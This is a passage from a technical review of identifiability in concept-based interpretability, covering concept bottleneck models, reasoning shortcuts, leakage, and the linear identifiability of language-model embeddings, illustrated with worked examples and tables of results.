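The most realistic test used a ResNet50 classifier trained on CUB-200, photographs of 200 bird species. The true components are unknown, so the team matched 30 discovered directions with human-annotated attributes. One DMA direction ran from black birds to white ones and matched the attribute "primary color: white". The average rank correlation with the matched attributes was 0.56 for DMA, 0.54 for IMA, 0.44 for PCA and 0.39 for ICA. ConceptSHAP, an earlier discovery method without an identifiability guarantee, nearly equaled DMA at 0.55. PCA's best single direction had a higher correlation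 than DMA's (0.79 against 0.70).

The theorems do not cover this test because they assume as many components as embedding dimensions, and this embedding has 512. Training a classifier also does little to preserve components that do not help with classification, so the classifier may not be faithful. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most real data do not strictly satisfy their assumptions.

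### Comparing classes without linearity

The results above require concepts to be linear in some representation. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, drop this requirement and use class labels instead. They assume that each class involves only some of the concepts, as in this example:

| Concept | Shark | Sea turtle | Snapping turtle |
|---|---|---|---|
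| Predator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shell | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lives in the ocean | Yes | Yes | No |

The first theorem states that comparing two classes can separate the concepts that belong to only one of them from all the concepts of the other. For example, comparing sharks with sea turtles separates "predator" from "shell" and "ocean".

Recovering every class-related concept requires what Zheng and colleagues call structural diversity. For each concept, there must be a set of classes in which only one class has that concept and the other classes together have all the remaining concepts. For "ocean", the shark and the snapping turtle form such a set, because only the shark lives in the ocean and the snapping turtle has both other concepts. The table meets the condition for all three concepts, so three classes can be enough, whereas the general theorem for auxiliary variables requires seven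 environments.

The proof relies on sparsity. The learned model must fit the data with no more links between classes and concepts than the true model has. If a learned variable mixed "predator" with "ocean", it would need links to all three classes, whereas "predator" alone needs only two.

In place of linearity, the theorem assumes that:

- The mixing function is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
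- The concepts are independent given the class.
- The links between classes and concepts are sufficiently diverse.
- The effects of the class variables on the concepts vary enough across the data.

The last assumption concerns derivatives with respect to the class variables, so it is harder to interpret when those variables are yes-or-no labels. Concepts that do not depend on the class, such as lighting, are recoverable only as a block unless the mixing is also sparse. Zheng and colleagues illustrate how their condition can fail with dog breeds. If every breed is furry and barks, comparing breeds cannot separate furriness from barking.

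In simulations, the method had higher MCCs when the data satisfied the structural conditions than when they did not. In pictures of clothes, changing one learned variable at a time altered a pullover's sleeve length, torso length or shoulder width. In photographs of faces, a variable for age changed the skin, eyes and face shape together. These image tests are weaker evidence than the simulations because the true concepts are unknown and the researchers named the variables by looking at the pictures.

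### Matching variables to names

Even perfect componentwise recovery yields only unnamed variables in an arbitrary order. In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) match these variables to human concepts using a small number of labelled examples. They assume that an earlier method has recovered the latent variables componentwise, and that each concept is a function of one of them.

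The method first predicts each concept from all the learned variables. It describes each variable by p features, which may be just the variable itself or a set of curves that allow nonlinear relationships. For concept i, it chooses the coefficients β that minimise

(1/n) ‖Cᵢ − Φβ‖² + λ√p Σⱼ ‖βʲ‖

Here n is the number of labelled examples, Cᵢ contains the labels, Φ contains the features, and βʲ contains the coefficients for variable j. The second term, a Group Lasso penalty, tends to set all the coefficients of an irrelevant variable to zero together. The method then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the largest total coefficient length, much as the MCC uses the pairing with the largest total correlation.

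The main theorem gives a suitable λ and guarantees that the whole pairing is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, provided every true relationship is strong enough compared with the noise. The required number of labelled examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Suppose each concept equals its standardised variable plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and no two learned variables have a correlation above 0.01. For a 95% guarantee, the bound requires about 310 labelled examples for ten concepts and about 430 for a hundred.

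However, the bound is very sensitive to correlation. If correlations can reach 0.05, ten concepts require about 10,300 examples, and the theorem does not apply to correlations of 1/14 (about 0.07) or more. This is a severe limit because concepts often occur together, though in simulations the method still worked with much stronger correlations. Fokkema and colleagues also offer a kernel version that handles more general relationships, but its guarantee holds only as the number of labels tends to infinity.

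They tested the method on simulated time series with ten causal variables and on rendered images from Temporal Causal3DIdent. The table shows the share of concepts that the linear version matched wrongly. The last column gives the average R² between concepts and their correct variables with 1,000 labels. DMS-VAE comes from the same earlier work as the simulated data.

| Data and source of the variables | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | R² |
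|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Simulated, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0.27 |
| Images, CITRIS | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0.43 |
| Images, iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0.47 |

A hundred labels were enough for nearly perfect matching in three of the four cases. But a correctly matched variable can still represent its concept poorly. In the second row, the method matched 98% of the concepts correctly with 1,000 labels, yet a linear function of the matched variable explained only 27% of the variance in the concept. Matching with neural networks was more accurate for the CITRIS variables, with 11% matched incorrectly at 20 labels, but took about a hundred times as much computing time.

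### Concepts that combine several variables

Matching one concept to one variable assumes that human concepts correspond to the variables that generated the data. Rajendran and colleagues object that people can invent unlimited concepts, many of them composite, and that these almost certainly do not correspond to the true latent variables. They note that the concept of a mobile phone did not exist a century ago. Even a perfect causal representation might therefore consist of variables that nobody finds meaningful.

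Their approach avoids the problem by recovering the concepts that someone chooses, whether or not those concepts generated the data. For example, "near the centre" depends on both the horizontal and the vertical position of the disc, but it can still be a direction in a suitable representation. However, someone must filter pictures by how close the disc is to the centre, so the approach cannot discover a concept that nobody has thought of.

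To allow for composite concepts, Fokkema and colleagues match each concept to a group of variables. The penalty already treats the features of one variable as a unit, and it can do the same for the features of several variables. "Near the centre" could then match a group that contains both the horizontal and vertical positions. Matching to groups also suits methods that recover variables only in blocks. In the image test with CITRIS, each concept matched a group of learned coordinates. The groups must be known before the matching starts, and each can belong to only one concept. "Near the centre" and "near the top" both need the vertical position, for example, but a one-to-one matching can assign it to only one of them.

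## Concept bottleneck models trained on task labels

A concept bottleneck model sets aside a place in the network for each concept, unlike the methods in the last section, which attach names to latent variables after training. A concept extractor turns an input into concept values, for example "black wings" and "hooked beak" for a photograph of a bird. An inference layer then predicts a label, such as the species, from those values. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. Users can look up which concepts led to a prediction, correct a wrong concept value, and see how the prediction changes.

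Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, divide such models by whether people have labelled the concepts. If they have, training minimises

L_label + λ L_concept

where the first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises wrong concept values, and λ sets the balance. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so it is tempting to drop the second term and let the task labels teach the network the concepts. Class labels helped to identify latent variables in an earlier section because each class had its own distribution of them. Here a rule computes the label from the concepts, and the network has to work back from the results to the concepts, and often to the rule as well.

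### Why correct labels are not enough

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, describe any such model by two maps. Let c be the true concepts behind an input. The map α takes c to the concept values that the extractor produces, and β takes those values to a label. If β\* is the true rule, a model fits the training data perfectly when

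β(α(c)) = β\*(c) for every c that occurs in the training data

The labels therefore constrain only the composition of the two maps. For any one-to-one map φ on the concept values, replacing α by φ∘α and β by β∘φ⁻¹ leaves every prediction unchanged. In the two-coin example, φ could replace "coin two shows heads" with "the coins agree". α can also merge concept values if the training labels never depend on the difference between them.

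Neuro-symbolic models have less freedom, because researchers can supply the rule as a logical formula and train only the extractor. Even then, a model may predict every training label correctly from the wrong concepts, a problem called a reasoning shortcut. For example, a driving system given the traffic rules can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still predict the correct action, because the car must stop for both.

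### A shortcut worked by hand

Suppose that each input shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 4, and the label is their sum. The network knows the rule of addition and uses the same extractor for both digits. The training data contain only four kinds of pair:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6

Write r(d) for the value that the extractor assigns to pictures of the digit d. The first pair requires r(0) + r(0) = 0, so r(0) = 0, and the second then gives r(1) = 1. From the other two, r(3) = 5 − r(2) and r(4) = 6 − r(2). No value can exceed 4, so r(2) must be at least 2, which leaves three solutions:

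| Values for 2, 3 and 4 | Prediction for 2 + 3 | Prediction for 2 + 4 | Prediction for 3 + 4 (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

All three solutions have perfect training accuracy, but two of them are shortcuts. Adding the pair 1 + 3 = 4 to the training data would leave only the correct solution. Adding one labelled picture of a 2 would do the same, as long as the extractor treats all 2s alike.

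If the network also has to learn the rule, it needs only two values. Suppose the extractor outputs "a" for 0 and 3, and "b" for 1, 2 and 4. The training pairs become (a, a), (a, b), (b, a) and (b, b), and a lookup table with the entries 0, 1, 5 and 6 gets all of them right. No renaming of these two values can recover the five digits.

### Identifying the concepts and the rule together

Some changes to the concepts are harmless. If the extractor outputs "7" for every 3 and "3" for every 7, and the inference layer swaps them back, a user only has to learn the new names. Bortolotti and colleagues say that a model has the *intended semantics* if

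α(c) = ψ(P c) and β(ĉ) = β\*(P⁻¹ψ⁻¹(ĉ))

where P reorders the concepts and ψ applies a separate one-to-one map to each. The first equation is componentwise identifiability for discrete concepts. The second requires the inference layer to undo the renaming and then apply the true rule, including for combinations of concepts that never occurred in training. A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a model that fits perfectly without the intended semantics. Its concepts may be wrong, or its rule, or both.

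Because the concepts are discrete, one can count the deterministic joint shortcuts. The count is the number of pairs (α, β) that fit the training data minus the number of pairs with the intended semantics. For two concepts with m values each, 2(m!)² pairs have the intended semantics, since one can swap the concepts and rename the values of each.

If there are no deterministic shortcuts, all perfect fits belong to one class of equivalent models, and the concepts and the rule are jointly identifiable. This theorem makes three assumptions:

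- The input determines the true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the label.
- The inference layer is never more confident when the extractor splits its probability between two concept vectors that lead to different labels than when it commits to one of them.

The third assumption makes a finite count sufficient. An uncertain extractor behaves like a mixture of deterministic ones. If the mixture includes one that gives a wrong label, the model cannot predict the right label with certainty, so it does not fit perfectly. The assumption holds for inference layers based on probabilistic logic, but a linear layer satisfies it only if its weights are extreme enough.

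Adding two digits from 0 to 9 meets the condition when every pair occurs in training and the same extractor processes each digit separately. If the extractor gave two digits the same value, the model would wrongly predict the same sum when either was paired with a 0, so all ten values must differ. Because every pair occurs, the data also determine every entry of the inference layer's table. The only remaining ambiguity is which value represents which digit.

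Now change the label to whether the sum is odd or even. With the rule given, an extractor fits if it preserves the parity of every digit or flips the parity of every digit. For the digits 0 to 3, each digit has two possible values in either case, which makes 16 + 16 = 32 solutions. Exchanging the two positions doubles this to 64, and all but one are shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues counted the shortcuts by computer, approximately in the harder cases:

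| Number of digits | Rule given | Rule learned | Rule learned, ignoring unused table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 6 | 2,980 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 17,400 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

The numbers in the third column are very large mainly because many of the models counted differ only in their response to concept values they never produce. The last column counts models that differ only in this way as one. In that column, learning the rule doubles the number of shortcuts for four digits and multiplies it by 16 for eight digits.

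### Addition, parity and coloured objects

Bortolotti and colleagues tested several models on three tasks, with five training runs each. Two tasks used pairs of handwritten digits, labelled with their sum or its parity. The third used Clevr, a set of rendered scenes with two to four objects that differ in shape, colour, material and size. A logical formula sorted the scenes into three classes, one of which required a large cube and a large cylinder.

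The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. Before scoring, the team matched the learned concept values to the true ones as well as possible. They tested the inference layer by feeding it the true concepts. None of these models received concept labels.

| Task | Model | Labels | Concepts | Inference layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | DeepProbLog (rule given) | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
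| Sum | Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Parity | DeepProbLog (rule given) | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Parity | Concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Parity | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Clevr | DeepProbLog (rule given) | 0.99 | 0.25 | – |
| Clevr | Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The results fit the theory well. On the task without shortcuts, the networks learned to recognise digits from task labels alone. On the other two, label accuracy stayed high while the concepts were mostly wrong. Deep Symbolic Learning probably learned parity instead of digits, since its score of 0.07 is exactly what an extractor would get by assigning one value to all even digits and another to all odd ones. Parity is the simplest concept that solves the task, and Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the merging of digits to neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions.

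Even without shortcuts, the model could still fail to learn the correct concepts and inference layer. The concept bottleneck in the table was trained with an extra term based on the entropy of its concept predictions. Without that term, its label score on the sum task was still 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its inference score to 0.37. A label score of 0.98 does not establish the perfect fit or the suitably confident inference layer that the theorem requires.

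Label accuracy is therefore weak evidence for which concept a coordinate represents. The relevant evidence is whether the task admits shortcuts. Researchers can count shortcuts in advance for small tasks with known rules, but not for a task like recognising bird species, where nobody can write down the rule.

### What concept labels and other remedies achieve

Labelling all the concepts makes α correct, but the inference layer can still be wrong. To show this, the team trained a concept bottleneck on the parity task using every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one, then tested it on the missing combination. The model can again fit the training data with a shortcut, by extracting the parity of each digit and subtracting the second from the first. This correctly gives 1 − 0 = 1 for (odd, even), but it gives −1 for (even, odd). "Rule labels" in the table means the team also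 trained the inference layer directly on true concepts and their labels.

| Concept labels | Rule labels | Label score, familiar pairs | Label score, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Only training with both kinds of label worked. With concept labels alone, the extractor could recognise the digits, but nothing in the training data determined the rule for the new pairs. Rule labels alone did not help because the extractor could still produce the wrong concepts.

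The team also tried three remedies that need no extra labels: contrastive learning; reconstruction, which requires a decoder to rebuild the picture from the concepts; and entropy maximisation, which spreads the predictions over all available values. On the ordinary parity task, contrastive learning stopped the extractor from merging digits, but none of the three improved the concepts or the inference layer, even in combination. More concept labels improved every measure.

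The failure of reconstruction is surprising because reconstruction should, in theory, rule out merging. In the worked example, both shortcuts give two digits the same value, so a decoder could not reliably draw the right digit from that value alone. But the decoder in these experiments also received style variables, which describe properties such as handwriting. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the network keeps style and concepts separate. If it does not, the style variables can encode the digit's identity and the concepts can stay merged.

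Another option is to train on several tasks that use the same concepts. The concepts then have to fit all the rules at once, so fewer shortcuts are possible. This requires enough different tasks, which may be hard to find.

### One labelled example per concept

A few labelled examples can be enough to identify the concepts if the rule is known. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) uses a single labelled picture, called an anchor, for each concept value. It builds on a method that Luca Andolfi and Eleonora Giunchiglia published in 2025.

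Their system, Soft-PNet, makes altered copies of each anchor and averages the network's representations of them to get a prototype m_c. It then assigns concept values to a new picture according to their distance from the prototypes:

p(c | x) ∝ exp(−‖f(x) − m_c‖²)

Suppose two pictures of digits are labelled with their sum, 10. Nine pairs are possible, from (1, 9) to (9, 1), and the label doesn't determine which is correct. Soft-PNet scores some of these pairs by how close the two pictures are to the corresponding prototypes, then trains the network towards the values in the high-scoring pairs. The rule excludes impossible pairs, and the anchors help choose among the rest.

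They compared Soft-PNet with a method that searches the possible solutions without anchors, and with the 2025 method, which uses anchors but needs a new loss function for each task. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs. The digits in each training pair were both even or both odd, while each test pair had one even and one odd digit. The Sudoku labels indicate only whether a 4 × 4 board is valid, and Kand-Logic contains scenes of coloured shapes.

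| Task and measure | No anchors | Anchors, 2025 method | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pairs: digits | 27.3% | 85.4% | 96.4% |
| Digit pairs: sums | 5.1% | 73.8% | 93.0% |
| Sudoku: digits | 31.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Sudoku: boards | 75.8% | 91.2% | 89.8% |
| Kand-Logic: shapes and colours | not tested | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Kand-Logic: scenes | not tested | 83.8% | 81.6% |

Sudoku is the clearest example of what the anchors contribute. Swapping all the 2s and 3s on a valid board leaves it valid, so a model cannot learn which symbol is a 2 from any number of labelled boards. The labels can at most separate the four digits from one another, so the anchors are needed to identify each one.

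Removing the anchors from Soft-PNet lowered digit accuracy on Sudoku to 90.0%, but keeping only one candidate solution per board lowered it more, to 73.0%. The anchors work only if the network places other pictures of a digit near that digit's prototype. This assumption is reasonable for handwritten digits and geometric shapes, but much less certain for a concept whose examples look very different from one another. Since all three tasks supply the rule, the results do not show whether anchors can also prevent joint shortcuts.

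### Leakage when the concepts are labelled

Even if the concepts have labels and the extractor predicts them accurately, a coordinate may encode information beyond its concept, which is called leakage. Suppose the score for "black wings" is 0.91 for crows and 0.99 for ravens. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, but the inference layer can use the difference to tell the species apart.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Ĉᵢ be the representation of concept Cᵢ, and let Y be the label. *Task leakage* means that I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), so the representation is more informative about the label than the concept is. *Inter-concept leakage* is defined the same way, with another concept in place of Y.

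Sinha and Zhang describe related evidence from Naveen Raman and colleagues, who masked the part of an image that contained a concept. The models still predicted values for the concept, so they must have relied on other parts of the image.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective. Training requires a coordinate to contain everything about its concept but allows it to contain other information too. A coordinate could even encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly. Shu and colleagues found the same asymmetry in generative models, where labels guarantee consistency but not restrictiveness.

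Their alternative, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty that makes each coordinate predictable from its concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the coordinate and a fixed target, +3 for yes and −3 for no. At the optimum, the coordinate's distribution depends only on the concept's label.

To measure leakage, they trained classifiers to predict other properties of an image, first from the concept labels alone and then from the labels and the representation together. The table shows how much adding the representation reduced the uncertainty about these properties on Shapes3D, where the task was to predict an object's shape and the labelled concepts were its colour and size.

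| Model | Leaked: floor and wall colour | Leaked: viewing angle | Accuracy on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 20.6% | 100% |
| Minimal bottleneck, strongest penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

An object's colour and size reveal almost nothing about its shape, yet the concept bottleneck predicted shape perfectly, so information about shape must have leaked through the coordinates labelled "colour" and "size". Removing this leakage with a penalty reduced accuracy to near the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes. The penalty was less effective on CIFAR-10, where the strongest version reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

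Because of leakage, a coordinate named "black wings" may predict black wings accurately and still encode other information. Editing the coordinate then overwrites that information too. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts sometimes increased the errors of ordinary concept bottlenecks.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that leakage is often necessary, because real sets of concepts are usually incomplete. If nobody has labelled "scales", a model restricted to the labelled concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. The paper therefore defines *benign leakage*. Each representation must split into a part C̄ᵢ that carries the concept, which is the part users edit, and a residual Rᵢ, with two conditions:

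- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals R contain everything in the input X that helps predict the label beyond the concepts.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). What concept i adds to the prediction, beyond the other concepts, is in C̄ᵢ.

Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that penalises wrong label predictions when every concept is set to its true value during training. The inference layer then learns to use the concept coordinates for the concepts and the residual for other information.

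The main test used CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, with only 22 labelled concepts. One model had 500 extra unlabelled coordinates. The other trained its inference layer on the true concepts, which leaves little room for leakage. The first model, which was leaky, identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, and the second identified 47.6%. They predicted the concepts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939 respectively.

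The leaky model also used the concepts in a similar way to the less leaky one. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five coordinates with the largest weights for each species, and the two models shared 4.3 of the five on average. Two training runs of the less leaky model shared 4.5. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.0. This is good evidence that a large residual need not displace the named coordinates.

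Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that users cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts, but argues that no model can fully explain its predictions if the concepts are incomplete. This argument seems to conflate explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model made its prediction. A model that uses only its 22 concepts cannot do the first, but its concept values fully explain its prediction. The leaky model is much more accurate, but its prediction depends partly on 500 unnamed coordinates. Under benign leakage, the concept's name applies only to C̄ᵢ, not to the residual.

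### When correcting a concept does harm

The two conditions are also weaker than they appear. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that correcting a concept can do unlimited harm even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired.

A simpler example than the one in their proof shows how this can happen. Let the label equal a single concept c, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The extractor outputs ĉ, which is occasionally wrong, and the residual contains the correction z = c − ĉ. The inference layer adds ĉ and z, so it is always right. Suppose c = 1 but the extractor outputs 0, so z = 1. If a user corrects the concept to 1, the residual stays the same and the prediction becomes 1 + 1 = 2. The combination ĉ = 1, z = 1 never occurs in training,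 so a different inference layer with the same training accuracy could make an arbitrarily bad prediction for it. Both conditions still hold approximately if the extractor's errors are rare.

Training with every concept set to its true value would expose this problem, but users rarely correct every concept. A model may have hundreds, and a user who corrects three creates a mixture of true and predicted values that this training does not cover. Verghese and colleagues found that the extra loss term reduced harm when users corrected every concept, but did not reliably prevent it when they corrected only some. They therefore also penalized any increase in the task loss as corrections accumulate. Using both terms made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller, and preserved accuracy on the concepts and the task.

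## The last layer of a language model

A language model is trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training data has no labels for concepts such as tense or sentiment. How far does next-token prediction alone determine the representation?

### Equal probabilities give linearly related embeddings

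The last step of most language models has the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here x is the context (the text so far), and f(x) is its embedding, the vector of d numbers in the network's last layer. The vector g(y) is the unembedding of token y, so g no longer denotes a mixing function. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that this form covers GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers, and proved that the form is linearly identifiable.

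Choose a reference token y₀. Dividing p(y | x) by p(y₀ | x) cancels the sum in the denominator, so

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, then its log-ratios are the same too:

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

Now take d other tokens and make their differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L. Build L′ from the second model in the same way. The d equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible,

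f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

The matrix A is the same for every context. The argument is similar to the one for time segments and class labels, except that tokens replace environments and the sum in the denominator replaces the Jacobian.

The diversity condition is the requirement that L and L′ be invertible. It needs at least d + 1 tokens, which is easy to satisfy. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and an embedding of 768 numbers. Roeder and colleagues add that randomly initialised weights produce exactly dependent differences with probability zero. The theorem doesn't involve latent variables, so it doesn't need them to be independent or the mixing to be invertible.

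Suppose d = 2 and the vocabulary is "rose", "fell" and "was", with "was" as the reference:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| g("rose") − g("was") | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| g("fell") − g("was") | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Embedding of one context | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |

In this context, both models give log-odds of 2 for "rose" against "was" and 1 for "fell" against "was", so both predict "rose" with probability 67%, "fell" with 24% and "was" with 9%. But the first coordinate is the log-odds of "rose" against "was" in model 1 and of "rose" against "fell" in model 2. Next-token training cannot favour either coordinate system. Statistical identifiability means that the two models agree up to a linear map, but it gives no reason for a coordinate of either model to match a human concept.

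To test the theorem on real models, Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for linear combinations of two representations that correlate as strongly as possible. The average correlation is 1 if one representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other. The models' last layers correlated with each other much more strongly than three earlier layers did, as expected, since the theorem covers only the last layer. But the four models have embeddings of different widths, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

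### Models of different widths

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models of different widths and dropped the diversity condition. Without that condition, an embedding may contain components that never affect a probability. For example, a model with embeddings (a, b) can be given a third coordinate, a². If every unembedding has a zero in the third position, the probabilities stay the same, but no linear map turns (a, b) into (a, b, a²).

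The theorem therefore compares only the components of the embeddings and unembedding differences that affect the log-ratios. Let P_F project onto the span of the embeddings and P_G onto the span of the unembedding differences. Let M be the image of P_F P_G, and N the orthogonal complement of its kernel. Projecting the embeddings onto M and the unembedding differences onto N leaves every log-ratio unchanged. Two models have the same next-token distribution exactly when M has the same dimension in both and invertible linear maps that preserve the log-ratios take one model's projected embeddings and projected unembeddings to the other's.

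Marconato and colleagues call the dimension of M the effective complexity. It equals the rank of the table of log-ratios, with one row per context and one column per token, so it depends only on the distribution. In the example it is 2 for both models, and the projection removes the coordinate a².

### All or none

Researchers have found many linear patterns in language models. Would another model with the same distribution have them too? Marconato and colleagues answer this for patterns that involve a context s, a query q and a reply. For instance, s could be "All roads lead to Rome", q "What is the written language?" and the reply "English". A model has *relational linearity* for q if one matrix A_q and one vector a_q satisfy

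f(s followed by q) = A_q f(s) + a_q for every context s

The embedding of the context alone then encodes the answer linearly. The full definition requires this only within a chosen subspace, such as the one relevant to language names.

If the two models have the same width and meet the diversity condition, the proof takes one line. Substituting f = A f′ and multiplying by A⁻¹ gives

f′(s followed by q) = A⁻¹A_q A f′(s) + A⁻¹a_q

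So the second model also has relational linearity, with a different matrix. In the general case, the theorem also requires the pattern to lie in the components that affect probabilities. Under that condition, either all models with a given next-token distribution have the property or none do. The table shows which linear properties this result covers.

| Property | Meaning | Shared by all models with the same distribution? |
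|---|---|---|
| Relational linearity | One linear map per query, plus a constant, gives the embedding after the query | Yes |
| Linear subspace | Certain directions in the context's embedding contain the log-odds of the replies | Yes, when it follows from relational linearity |
| Linear probing | A linear classifier on the context's embedding reproduces the probabilities of the replies | Yes, when it follows from relational linearity |
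| Parallel differences | "easy" to "easiest" runs parallel to "lucky" to "luckiest" | Only after projection onto N |

Marconato and colleagues also define a relational form of steering and give conditions under which it follows from relational linearity.

The theorem doesn't explain why any model has these properties. It also doesn't single out human concepts, since the definitions apply equally to queries made of random characters. Finally, it doesn't explain why researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the main directions of variation, where large irrelevant components could hide them. Either the diversity condition holds in practice, or something else about training or architecture keeps the irrelevant components small.

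In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested whether relational linear probing holds in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained a linear probe on a sentence's embedding alone to reproduce the probabilities the model gives when asked about that sentence. For the tense of a sentence, the last-layer probe matched Llama's probabilities very closely (KL divergence of about 0.02) and Gemma's less closely (about 0.23). In the middle layers, the probe predicted Llama's most likely answer about a sentence's language with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.62 for Gemma. This difference doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two models have different next-token distributions.

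The test also shows that a linear property can differ from a human concept. When asked whether sentences were subjective, Llama did slightly worse than always giving the most common answer (F1 of 0.63 against 0.64). The probe still predicted Llama's answers with an F1 of 0.88, so the property it found was closer to Llama's judgement than to subjectivity.

### Assuming that concepts generate the text

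Connecting embeddings to concepts requires assumptions about how text is generated. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that discrete latent concepts c generate both the context x and the next token y. The concepts may cause one another in any way, but x and y are independent given c. Different values of c may produce the same text, whereas most of the earlier theorems require an injective mixing function.

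Under this model, Bayes' rule gives, for any possible setting c of all the concepts,

log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y)

Liu and colleagues average this equation over the settings, weighted by p(c | y), and subtract the same equation for y₀. The left side becomes the familiar f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), and solving for f(x) as before gives

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The vector in brackets lists the log-probability of every setting of the concepts given the context. The last term of Bayes' rule becomes the error. Besides a perfect fit and the diversity condition, Liu and colleagues use three assumptions to make the error small:

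- The context and next token together almost determine the concepts, so the likeliest setting has probability 1 − ε for a small ε.
- The tokens used in the diversity condition suggest almost the same concepts. The total variation distance between p(c | y) and p(c | y₀) must be small compared with 1/|log ε|.
- For a given context, replacing y₀ with y changes log p(c | x, y₀) by at most a small δ, for every c.

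If the approximation holds, it explains why "man" minus "woman" resembles "king" minus "queen". Each pair differs only in gender, so only the log-probabilities for gender change, and A maps that change to roughly the same vector for both pairs.

The third assumption is much stronger than it looks. By Bayes' rule,

p(c | x, y) / p(c | x, y₀) = [p(y | c) / p(y₀ | c)] · [p(y₀ | x) / p(y | x)]

If the left side is near 1 for every c, the odds of y against y₀ are nearly the same in every context. For example, the odds of "rose" against "fell" would be almost the same after good news as after bad. Liu and colleagues describe the condition as applying to the concept settings relevant to the text, which is more plausible, but their formula covers all settings.

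Even an exact linear relation might not be enough to recover the concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million joint settings, while an embedding has a few thousand entries. The matrix A then has far more columns than rows, so many different sets of probabilities could give the same embedding.

Nobody knows the true concept probabilities for real text, so Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models. They used 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in one binary concept. For each concept, they computed the difference between the two embeddings and trained a linear classifier. Each classifier's weights should align with the embedding difference for its own concept but not with the differences for other concepts. The 27-by-27 table of alignments was indeed close to the identity matrix.

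This is weak support for the theory. The classifiers learned from the same pairs that defined the differences, so they would tend to align with those differences whether or not the theory is true. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also usually close to perpendicular.

### When the distributions are only close

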